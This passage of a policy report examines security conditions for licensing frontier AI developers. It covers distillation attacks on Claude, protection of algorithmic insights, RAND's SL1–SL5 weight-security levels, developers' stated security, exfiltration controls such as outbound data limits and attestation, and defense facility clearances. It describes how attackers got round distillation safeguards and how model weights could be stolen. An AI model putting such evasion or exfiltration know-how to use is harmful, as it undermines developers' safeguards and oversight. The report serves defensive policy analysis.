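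The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend detection too, along with sharing intelligence among developers, cloud platforms and resellers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but an agency should hesitate to require this. Illicit requests are hard to distinguish from the many legitimate ones, as SecurityWeek reported, so an innocent software company could get worse answers without knowing why.

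The best argument for using a license to require such measures of every frontier developer is a case involving the Chinese company Zhipu. Anthropic found that Zhipu tried to distill the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Zhipu's employees chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker, so Anthropic's improvement had partly moved the problem to a competitor.

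For the most dangerous models, restricting access may work better than any monitoring. Anthropic had detected no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. This is weak evidence, since some attempts may have gone undetected, but restricting access does leave fewer accounts to monitor.

Licensees cannot control some distillation routes. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as much harder to stop than direct attacks. A House bill instead targets the companies doing the distilling. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require assessments of such attacks and a public list of those responsible, and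 authorize sanctions against them.

### Algorithmic insights

Know-how is the most contested candidate for protection. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a better architecture, a method for cleaning training data or a way to run a finished model more cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

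Insights are valuable because they reduce the need for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of unpublished improvements could match a model's performance using an eighth of the computation otherwise needed. That is an upper limit on the reduction, since a thief would get only some of the improvements and would already know others.

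A thief who steals model weights gets one working model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using the method requires chips, data and skilled engineers, so a large foreign AI company could gain a great deal from it, while a terrorist group would gain little unless it found a buyer.

To find out how insights leak, the researchers consulted 20 experts in a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews. They cataloged 44 methods of attack in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords and bribery to tampering with suppliers. Most carry over from RAND's earlier work on weights, but six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, exploiting former employees and drawing out information in conversation. The experts worried most about people, and they rated some methods, such as using exposed passwords, as feasible even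 for amateurs.

Insights are hard to contain, and better software won't fix that. A developer can keep weights off every laptop, but researchers have to read, discuss and alter the techniques they work on. Even the most valuable insights can be small. Workshop participants said that the core idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

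Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, modeled on RAND's levels for weights. The main principle is compartmentalization, or dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

- Level 1 adds a few measures, such as intrusion detection, to basic security.
- Level 2 limits sensitive research to the teams that need it and sets exit procedures for departing staff.
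- Level 3 adds formal sensitivity labels and an insider-threat program, and bans personal devices for AI research.
- Level 4 puts work on insights on isolated networks, restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report relationships.
- Level 5 bans remote work on insights, requires cleared staff and includes living quarters on site.

These levels describe what it would probably take to protect an insight from a given attacker, but not which insights deserve protection. The experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing were worth the cost, while those from intelligence work mostly thought they were essential against states.

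### Whether the license should cover insights

The case for covering insights is that a rule limited to weights protects one generation of models but leaves the methods for building the next exposed. A determined state would go after the weights or the insights, whichever were easier to steal. The lower security levels are also cheap, and many developers probably already meet much of what they require.

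An agency can't count ideas or safely list them. Researchers also change jobs, and because California bans most non-compete agreements, they can leave one AI company and immediately join a rival. Trade-secret law forbids them to take documents or use their old employer's secrets, but nobody can clearly separate those secrets from an experienced researcher's judgment. If a developer could lose its license over what former staff remember, it would have a strong reason to make leaving difficult.

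A duty to protect any technique that improves AI could also turn an ordinary conference paper into a violation. Researchers published both the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and the field built on them. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because someone else finds them, so the developer would have to protect information that is no longer secret.

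A license could avoid much of this by covering the places where developers record insights rather than the ideas themselves. The licensee would have to protect its training code, design documents and internal research reports at level 2 or 3, but could still publish what it chose. Staff could still change jobs, but they could not take the files with them. This fits the RAND framework, which allows a developer to protect its weights at a higher level than its insights.

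Whether light protection for insights is enough depends on whom the government fears. Small groups without data centers need finished weights, so stolen insights would be of little use to them. A rival state with plenty of chips could use stolen techniques to build an equivalent model, and keeping those techniques from its intelligence services would require the restrictions of levels 4 and 5. Those restrictions might slow American research enough to shrink the lead they are meant to protect.

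## Five security levels and where developers stand

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) and five matching classes of attackers, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Company policies and news reports already use the security levels, so a licensing agency would probably start from them too.

### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. From the interviews and published material, they listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. They included a method if they found evidence that attackers had used it, if several experts said attackers had used it in secret, or if most of the experts who commented on it judged it new but likely.

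The experts then rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defenses and the attacker ran a single operation. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each score is RAND's summary of their opinions rather than a calculated average.

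These ratings largely determined which protections each level needs. A defense against an attack method goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. For eight of the methods, every class up to OC3 scored 1 but OC4 or OC5 scored higher, so only developers worried about foreign states need to defend against them. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to make sure the failure of one defense would not expose the weights.

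The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about bribery, physical break-ins and tampering with suppliers, and about what the strongest states can do. RAND warns that its ratings may be too low, because state hackers often go undetected for years and most of their best-funded attacks never become public. The evidence is therefore weakest for the higher levels, which a license for the most dangerous models would depend on.

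### The attackers and the protections

RAND defines each class of attacker by the people, time and money available for one operation.

| Level | Attacker it would probably stop | Size of the operation | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
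| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Copy-resistant software, approval by several people, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

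The OC3 figures describe an outside group, but the class also includes a single disgruntled employee. RAND groups the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ. The budgets cover only the operation itself. An intelligence service has already paid for its hackers and tools, so $10 million buys it far more than it would buy a newcomer.

SL2 mostly means doing ordinary security thoroughly. The developer keeps the weights off laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system and logs every sensitive action. Gathering copies of the weights onto a few monitored servers matters most for reaching higher levels, because many stronger protections are impossible without it. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a developer at that level.

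At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker is already inside or knows the system better than the people who built it. Few employees can access the weights, and they do so through software that lets them run the model without copying the weights. The developer sets up at least two independent layers of security and checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. It also hires an elite outside team to attack the system and gives that team access to the design and code. SL3 also includes NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard that defense contractors already follow.

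Many of the protections SL4 adds are in hardware. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to switch off a software limit on outgoing data, but not one built into a separate device. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while using it, and for shielding against the simplest ways of reading a machine's stray electromagnetic signals. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies. A later draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, begins to set out detailed requirements for that level.

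### What a level does not guarantee

Each security level is defined by a result, and its list of protections is only an estimate of the minimum needed to achieve it. RAND says its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, calls them preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

A developer could install everything on the SL3 list and still lose its weights because an engineer configured one server wrongly. Rigid lists can also draw a security team's attention away from the weaknesses of its own system. Developers still need the list to know what to build, so a sensible license would use it as a starting point and also require the developer to show that its protections work when a hired team attacks them.

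Even a developer that actually meets SL4 can lose its weights to a state. SL4 means the system can probably stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services, and RAND says the most capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. RAND doesn't put a number on "most", but if the developer had a 95% chance of stopping each operation and faced ten with independent outcomes, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

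The lists of protections also become outdated. RAND rated what attackers could do in 2024, and it defines attackers by their people and budgets. If AI tools now let one person do in weeks what used to take ten professionals several months, an OC2 attacker can do what once required OC3, and the 2024 list for SL2 is no longer enough to reach SL2. A statute that copied the list would get weaker every year. A better statute would name the type of attacker developers must withstand and let the agency update the protections.

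RAND studied only the theft of weights, whereas a security condition should also cover tampering with them. Many of the same protections help against both, because they keep intruders away from the weights. But a limit on outgoing data does not stop an intruder from altering the model in place, so a license would need extra rules about tampering.

### Matching levels to danger

An agency could choose a level by asking who would want to steal a model and could do serious harm with it. Terrorists would want a model that can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. RAND places well-resourced terrorist organizations in OC3, so the license would require SL3. A model that could automate most AI research would be more useful to a state with large data centers, which suggests SL4 or SL5. Nuclear regulators similarly use a design basis threat, an official description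 of the attacker a licensee must be able to defeat.

The weakness of this method is that thieves can pass on what they steal. A foreign intelligence service might take the first model for commercial reasons and guard it badly. Terrorists could then get it without attacking the developer. SL3 is therefore a minimum for that model.

Developers have drawn up maps of their own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

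- If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, all developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft.
- If it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, they should have security roughly in line with SL4. The same goes for a model that can fully automate the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up.

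The recommendation for automated research seems too weak for its purpose. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that theft will not help even teams backed by top-tier states cause a catastrophe. But SL4 is not meant to stop a leading state that makes the theft a top priority, so the stated goal is closer to SL5. Anthropic adds that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, whose members need not treat each other as threats. On this view, the necessary level of security depends partly on diplomacy, and an agency might have to change it after a treaty is signed or collapses.

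Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels more directly. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework calls for about SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. SL2 looks low for a model that could help with a biological attack, since RAND puts better-funded terrorists in OC3. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework doesn't use the RAND scale. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and lists security controls for models that reach High. OpenAI had not yet worked out which controls would be enough for Critical, and said it would halt development until it had.

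These differences affect the public as well as the companies, because thieves, like distillers, can target whichever developer has the weakest defenses. The weakest of the three policies therefore partly determines how much protection the public gets. The problem would remain if an agency let each licensee decide which security level its models need.

### From promises to recommendations

The SL4 recommendation is not a promise by Anthropic to reach SL4. For its own part, the company plans to maintain or improve what it calls ASL-3 protections, and to carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers if its models reach the threshold for automated research. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale of Anthropic's own that is easy to confuse with RAND's.)

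Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this included a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required measures in place in time. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

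The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unsatisfying in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, a company that does less is by definition not doing enough. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because a company can add to a problem that it can't solve alone.

Together, the two points make a fairly good case for a license. A license would bind all the competitors, so none of them would lose ground by spending money on security. Anthropic writes that the best way to put its recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their arguments are adequate. A company gives up little by supporting a rule that nobody has imposed yet. But Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause just as its models were becoming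 more dangerous, which is a reason not to rely on voluntary commitments.

### Where developers stood in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) also put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

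Anthropic replied that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because RAND's own SL3 list calls for testers who can see the design and the code. Without that access, nobody could confirm that a company had reached SL3. Showing that a company falls short is easier, because one missing protection may be enough and outsiders sometimes learn of one from staff or a public incident. But outside assessors can also miss protections that exist, so the finding that the companies are "just below" SL3 is probably more precise than the evidence allows.

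Anthropic's risk report from August is better evidence that the company is not at SL4. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reviews the report in detail, says that the ASL-3 protections are designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that higher standard. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so the admission is convincing evidence about Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about competitors, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect.

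ASL-3's exclusion of insiders also helps explain the dispute over SL3, which RAND designed to stop insiders as well as criminals. A company could therefore meet its own ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3, so Rosen's remark and Anthropic's description of its security could both be true.

The risk report lists ten protections for the weights, including approval by two people for access and limits on outgoing data. RAND introduces limits on outgoing data only at SL4, where it expects hardware to enforce them. A company can therefore have something close to an SL4 protection while lacking part of SL3, and a single grade wouldn't show this. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten protections without identifying which six, so readers can't work out the details, but a licensing agency could insist on reading the caveats.

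There are a few public signs of weakness below SL4:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts.
- In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which remained within reach for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they did not get the weights, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But SL3 expects suppliers to have security that matches the developer's.
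- In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. The speaker did not name a company, but any developer that allowed this would fail SL2.

These incidents suggest that an agency should check basic security measures before it spends much time on electromagnetic shielding, though none of them proves that a company is at a particular level.

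Both companies have been hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend against state espionage, as Constantin (2026) reported in November in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. These hires should help, since RAND's SL3 list calls for a security team with direct experience of advanced attackers. But reaching SL4 takes more than recruitment. Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, strengthen their control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures could slow the development of new models.

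Protecting weights will also get harder, for several reasons given in Anthropic's risk report. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenses are maturing. As developers verify their customers more strictly and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants an unrestricted model. A developer at SL3 would therefore have to keep improving its security to stay at that level.

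Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". If a license required SL4 immediately, Anthropic would fail by its own account, and OpenAI would fail if the reported reviews are roughly accurate. The agency would then need a plan for a market in which no leading developer qualifies. Requiring SL3 would be more realistic, but both companies are so close to the threshold that an agency could not tell whether either meets it without an on-site inspection.

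## Technical controls on copies of the weights and outbound data

An agency can't inspect a security level directly, so a license that requires SL3 or SL4 has to specify specific controls. The forum post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that stolen weights leave a data center either on a physical object, such as a hard drive, or through its internet connection. No single control blocks both routes against every attacker, so a license would need to require several.

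### Fewer copies in fewer places

The simplest control is to keep fewer copies. Every machine that stores the weights needs updates and monitoring, and an intruder only has to find one that somebody neglected. A May 2025 Anthropic report describes two security standards, and even the lower one limits storage of the weights to approved systems.

A commercial service can only reduce the number of copies of the weights so far, because it runs on many machines and needs spares in case a data center fails. Limiting copies also fails when someone makes an unrecorded copy, such as a backup or a file for a quick experiment. A developer could then shorten its official list without reducing the real number of copies. A license should therefore require the developer to search for unrecorded copies as well as keep the list.

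### Encryption and protected processors

If the developer encrypts the stored weights, an intruder who copies the disk can't use them without the key, which the developer can keep in a separate hardware device that never reveals it. But the processor has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server while the model is running may be able to read them from memory.

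Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which the server's operating system and administrators can't read. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed record of the software it loaded, and the developer can trace the signature to the manufacturer. The developer releases the decryption key only if the attestation is correct.

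Confidential computing slows a model only slightly when it is answering requests. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off. A large model ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight chips slowed by 10 to 13%, because the chips had to encrypt what they sent one another. Poorly configured software could increase the slowdown in running a model to between 30 and 40%.

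Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but outside results are similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a 4 to 8% loss on NVIDIA's older H100 chips. The training figure is less certain because frontier training runs use many connected machines, and Asad and Grunseid tested only one.

None of these measurements show that the protection works. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that manufacturers have tended to give up resistance to physical attack in return for speed, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator than against someone who can open the machine. Attestation also identifies the software without showing that it is safe, so an approved program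 with a flaw that leaks data will still produce a valid attestation.

### Tying the weights to approved hardware

Attestation could also give a developer some control over copies held by cloud companies and customers. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for this purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how it works:

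1. The host holds encrypted weights and asks a key broker for a challenge that works only once.
2. The host's hardware produces an attestation that ties the challenge to the software now running and to a temporary key for this launch.
3. The broker checks that the signatures are genuine, recent and unrevoked.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this launch can open. Otherwise the host gets nothing.

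This would suit a license that makes the developer responsible for its hosts, because the developer could refuse the key to any machine the agency hadn't approved. The developer could also withdraw permission later, though that wouldn't recover weights a host had already extracted.

The evidence that it works is thin so far. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the host in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of the AI chip. An agency shouldn't accept a passing score as proof that any particular host is secure. Even on real hardware, the broker can't distinguish a chip's signature from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key, because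 both are valid.

### Isolated networks and hardened interfaces

A developer can go further and disconnect the machines that hold the weights from the internet. The SL5 Standard has the most detailed plan for this. Version 0.1 was published in March 2026 by a nonprofit task force that includes government specialists, data center operators and security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

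The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a widely used catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's text and adds guidance or specific values for a particular use. This one covers 43 controls in ten families, including 11 on protecting systems and communications and 9 on the supply chain. The task force chose controls that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, chips with new security features and a vetted workforce. A developer that met all 43 would still not reach SL5, because the draft leaves many other necessary controls to existing standards and later versions.

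The plan has an outer network with no connection to the internet, though it can link several sites, including researchers' offices, through pairs of encryption devices from different suppliers. This network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which house the machines that use the weights. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Transfers that exceed the enclave's outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

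Isolation can fail because the developer still has to bring in training data, software and replacement parts, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. The draft requires the developer to hold outside data in a staging area and screen it, but states that even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible components, which suits a model that a company uses internally to automate AI research. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, asked in *Security* whether a developer could still run models for users at SL5. A license that required complete isolation for a commercial model would nearly ban the sale of access to it.

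A less drastic option is a hardened interface, the copy-resistant software that SL3 calls for. It accepts only a short list of requests, so a thief with an employee's password has no command for copying a file. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft that no standards body has adopted, suggests stricter release rules for some information than for ordinary answers. That information includes the weights and the model's logits, which are the raw scores it gives to each possible next token.

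An interface can have flaws like any other software. It can also leak data through a combination of operations that are harmless individually. The SL5 draft says current chips have no mechanism to prevent such leaks. It suggests having the chip enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only bundles of operations that the developer has verified in advance.

### How long a stolen model takes to leave

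Limits on outbound data rely on the weights being large. A trillion-weight model that takes up two terabytes is 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the minimum time a thief needs to send the model out. The last column gives this time for the 4-bit compressed copy.

| Outbound limit | Full model, 2 terabytes | Compressed copy, 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
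| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the thief has the whole connection and never has to stop. A real theft would probably take longer.

A hardware-enforced limit on outbound data works no matter how an intruder got in. But it only gives the developer time to notice the theft, and even 185 days is not enough if nobody is monitoring for it.

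Anthropic had "preliminary" limits on outbound data in place by May 2025 and called them more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower them until an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems.

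### Why a cap on volume is not enough

Outbound data is hard to cap for a popular model because the service legitimately sends so much of it. Suppose a service generates a million tokens a second and sends each as four bytes. That is 4 megabytes, or 32 megabits, a second. At that rate, the service sends out two terabytes, the size of the model, in just under six days. A cap of 1 megabit a second would block 97% of its traffic, while a cap of 32 megabits a second would let out the equivalent of 32 copies of the model in 185 days.

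The SL5 draft's outbound limit depends on a protected model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and the draft calls for other controls where that isn't true. For the service described above, that condition fails within a week.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* was more hopeful. It argued that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights. A trillion-weight model generating a million tokens a second would produce a trillion tokens in 12 days, though a very expensive model with few users might not reach that total. The author, Ryan Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, guessed that there was a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

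Compressing the answers allows a tighter cap. The developer puts copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The outside copy can predict much of what the strong model will write, so the protected side only has to send corrections. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* to shrink chatbot conversations from about 17 bits per token to about 1.7. At that rate, the million-token service would take 109 days to emit two terabytes, up from six. Weights are generally harder to compress than text, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. Still, the same traffic would equal a 500-gigabyte copy in 27 days.

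Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which the strong model only answers yes-or-no questions from a weaker one. With ten answers (ten bits), the weaker model solved 7% to 72% of the problems it had failed but a stronger model could solve, depending on the test. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and on the easier tests the weaker model did almost as well when it answered its own questions. The strong model also had the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in a real service. The method might eventually suit a model too dangerous to serve normally, but these results don't show that it could replace full answers.

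Since some outbound traffic has to remain, the developer needs to check what it contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether outgoing answers are ones the model would have produced, which limits how much stolen data could be hidden among them. It also recommends that a server send messages only in reply to incoming requests, so that a thief can't start a transfer from inside. The checks, like the limit on outbound traffic, should run on separate hardware. Redwood Research notes that even perfect checks would not stop an intruder from using the model where it is.

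### Which controls can be measured

A requirement is measurable if two competent inspectors would agree on whether a developer meets it. Parts of the SL5 draft are easily measurable, such as the requirement that certain server racks weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels across a stated range of frequencies. But the draft gives no figure for the limit on outbound data, which is meant to stop theft of the weights when every other control has failed. Developers set that limit themselves, based on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

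| Control | What a license could measure | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Every copy is on a list, and a search finds no others | How many copies the service needs |
| Encryption | Stored weights are encrypted, with keys in approved hardware | Which programs may use the keys |
| Confidential computing and hardware-bound custody | No machine gets a key without a valid attestation | Whether the approved software is safe and the chip resists physical attack |
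| Isolated network | No connection to an outside network | Whether incoming data and parts are clean |
| Hardened interface | Only listed requests work, and none returns weights | Whether permitted requests can leak data in combination |
| Outbound limit | Hardware caps the total rate | Whether the permitted traffic is what it appears to be |

An agency would do better to set a minimum time for sending out a copy of the weights than a maximum speed for outbound data, because models differ in size. It could require that the smallest usable copy take at least 90 days to leave through all the developer's connections combined. For a 500-gigabyte copy, that would limit outbound data to about half a megabit a second, enough for roughly 300,000 tokens a second at the compression Rinberg and colleagues achieved. A busier service would need an exception, which the agency could grant if the developer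 also checked the content of its traffic.

Ninety days is an example. The right number depends on how quickly the developer notices a theft, which an agency can also measure. The NIST control that the SL5 draft builds on already calls for regular exfiltration tests, so a hired team could start sending out a harmless file the same size as the weights and time how long the developer takes to stop it.

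## Facility clearances in defense contracting

The United States already requires defense contractors to meet security conditions before they can see classified information. The government must first grant the company a facility clearance, which depends as much on who owns and runs the company as on its buildings. The system dates from a 1993 executive order. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), codified at 32 CFR Part 117, sets out the rules.

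The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, runs the facility clearance system for the military and 35 other agencies. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security*, an April 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

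### How a company gets a clearance

A company can't apply for its own clearance. Under the manual's section on granting clearances, the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance. The sponsor must need the company for work that involves classified information. Sponsorship can begin while the company is still bidding. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer, explains that a standard form in the contract papers proves the need and states the level of clearance the work requires.

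DCSA then examines the company, which must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. The company signs a security agreement with the Department of Defense and appoints a senior management official, a facility security officer and an official in charge of its insider-threat program. All three must normally be US citizens, and each needs a personal clearance at the facility's level. A small company can give one person more than one of these jobs. The senior management official can't delegate accountability for the facility. At an AI developer, this rule would stop a chief executive from shifting responsibility for a security failure to the security team.

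Other people with power over the company, such as a majority shareholder, must either get a clearance or be formally excluded. To exclude someone, the board declares that the person will have no access to classified information and can't harm the company's classified work. Exclusion would be useful for an AI developer with an investor who fails vetting. It would be much harder to use for a founder who controls most of the votes, because the board could hardly declare that the founder has no influence over how the company protects its weights.

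According to *A Guide to Facility Security Clearances*, DCSA advertises 45 days to process a facility clearance, but it usually takes several months and sometimes up to a year. ISI Defense, which wrote the guide, sells help with the process. Personal clearances alone could account for most of that time. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, the fastest 90% of industry cases took 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. The targets are 75 and 40 days, according to the employers' guide *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. DCSA can grant an interim clearance while it finishes the investigations.

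Paperwork causes further delay. DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 clearance packages a year and was returning 67% of them as incomplete in December 2025, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. An AI agency that copied this whole procedure could hold up a start-up for most of a year before inspecting its systems. The agency could avoid much of the delay by inspecting those systems while the personnel investigations were under way.

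A facility clearance doesn't show that a company can store classified material safely, because DCSA approves storage separately. About 8,000 cleared facilities, nearly two-thirds of the total, keep no classified material on site because their employees see it at government offices or other contractors' premises. An AI license would depend mostly on this kind of storage approval, since every licensee would hold model weights worth stealing.

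### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company fails the ownership test if a foreign interest could use its power over the company to reach classified information or disrupt classified work. The company must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form, and DCSA weighs them together, considering the foreign country's record of espionage, any government ownership and the sensitivity of the information. A company that fails can't get a clearance until it has dealt with the problem to DCSA's satisfaction.

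The remedy becomes stricter as the foreign owner's power increases.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board identifies the owner and its shares, certifies that it will not get classified information, and confirms this every year |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
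| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority, and access to Top Secret and other especially sensitive information generally requires a separate finding that it serves the national interest |
| Effective control, where the company needs unrestricted access | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens cast the owner's votes independently, while the owner keeps the financial benefit |

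Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner can keep a veto over a few major decisions, such as selling the company or filing for bankruptcy. Every remedy except the board resolution requires the board to have a permanent security committee, which DCSA meets with at least once a year.

DCSA can also ask for supplementary plans. One controls what employees and visitors who aren't US citizens can see. Another separates the company's networks from those of its foreign owner, including email servers and remote administration. The company generally can't share an address with its foreign parent. These plans would suit an AI developer well because they deal with the practical ways an owner might gain access to a file.

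The process is slow for companies whose ownership changes often. A company must report significant changes in foreign influence within 30 days. At a March 2026 meeting, an industry representative asked for more time to collect the details, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026). Industry representatives told GAO that approval of a reported change can take a year, and that DCSA's computer system accepts only one change at a time. A developer that raised money every six months could have an out-of-date file for years.

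### Foreign investors, overseas data centers and cloud landlords

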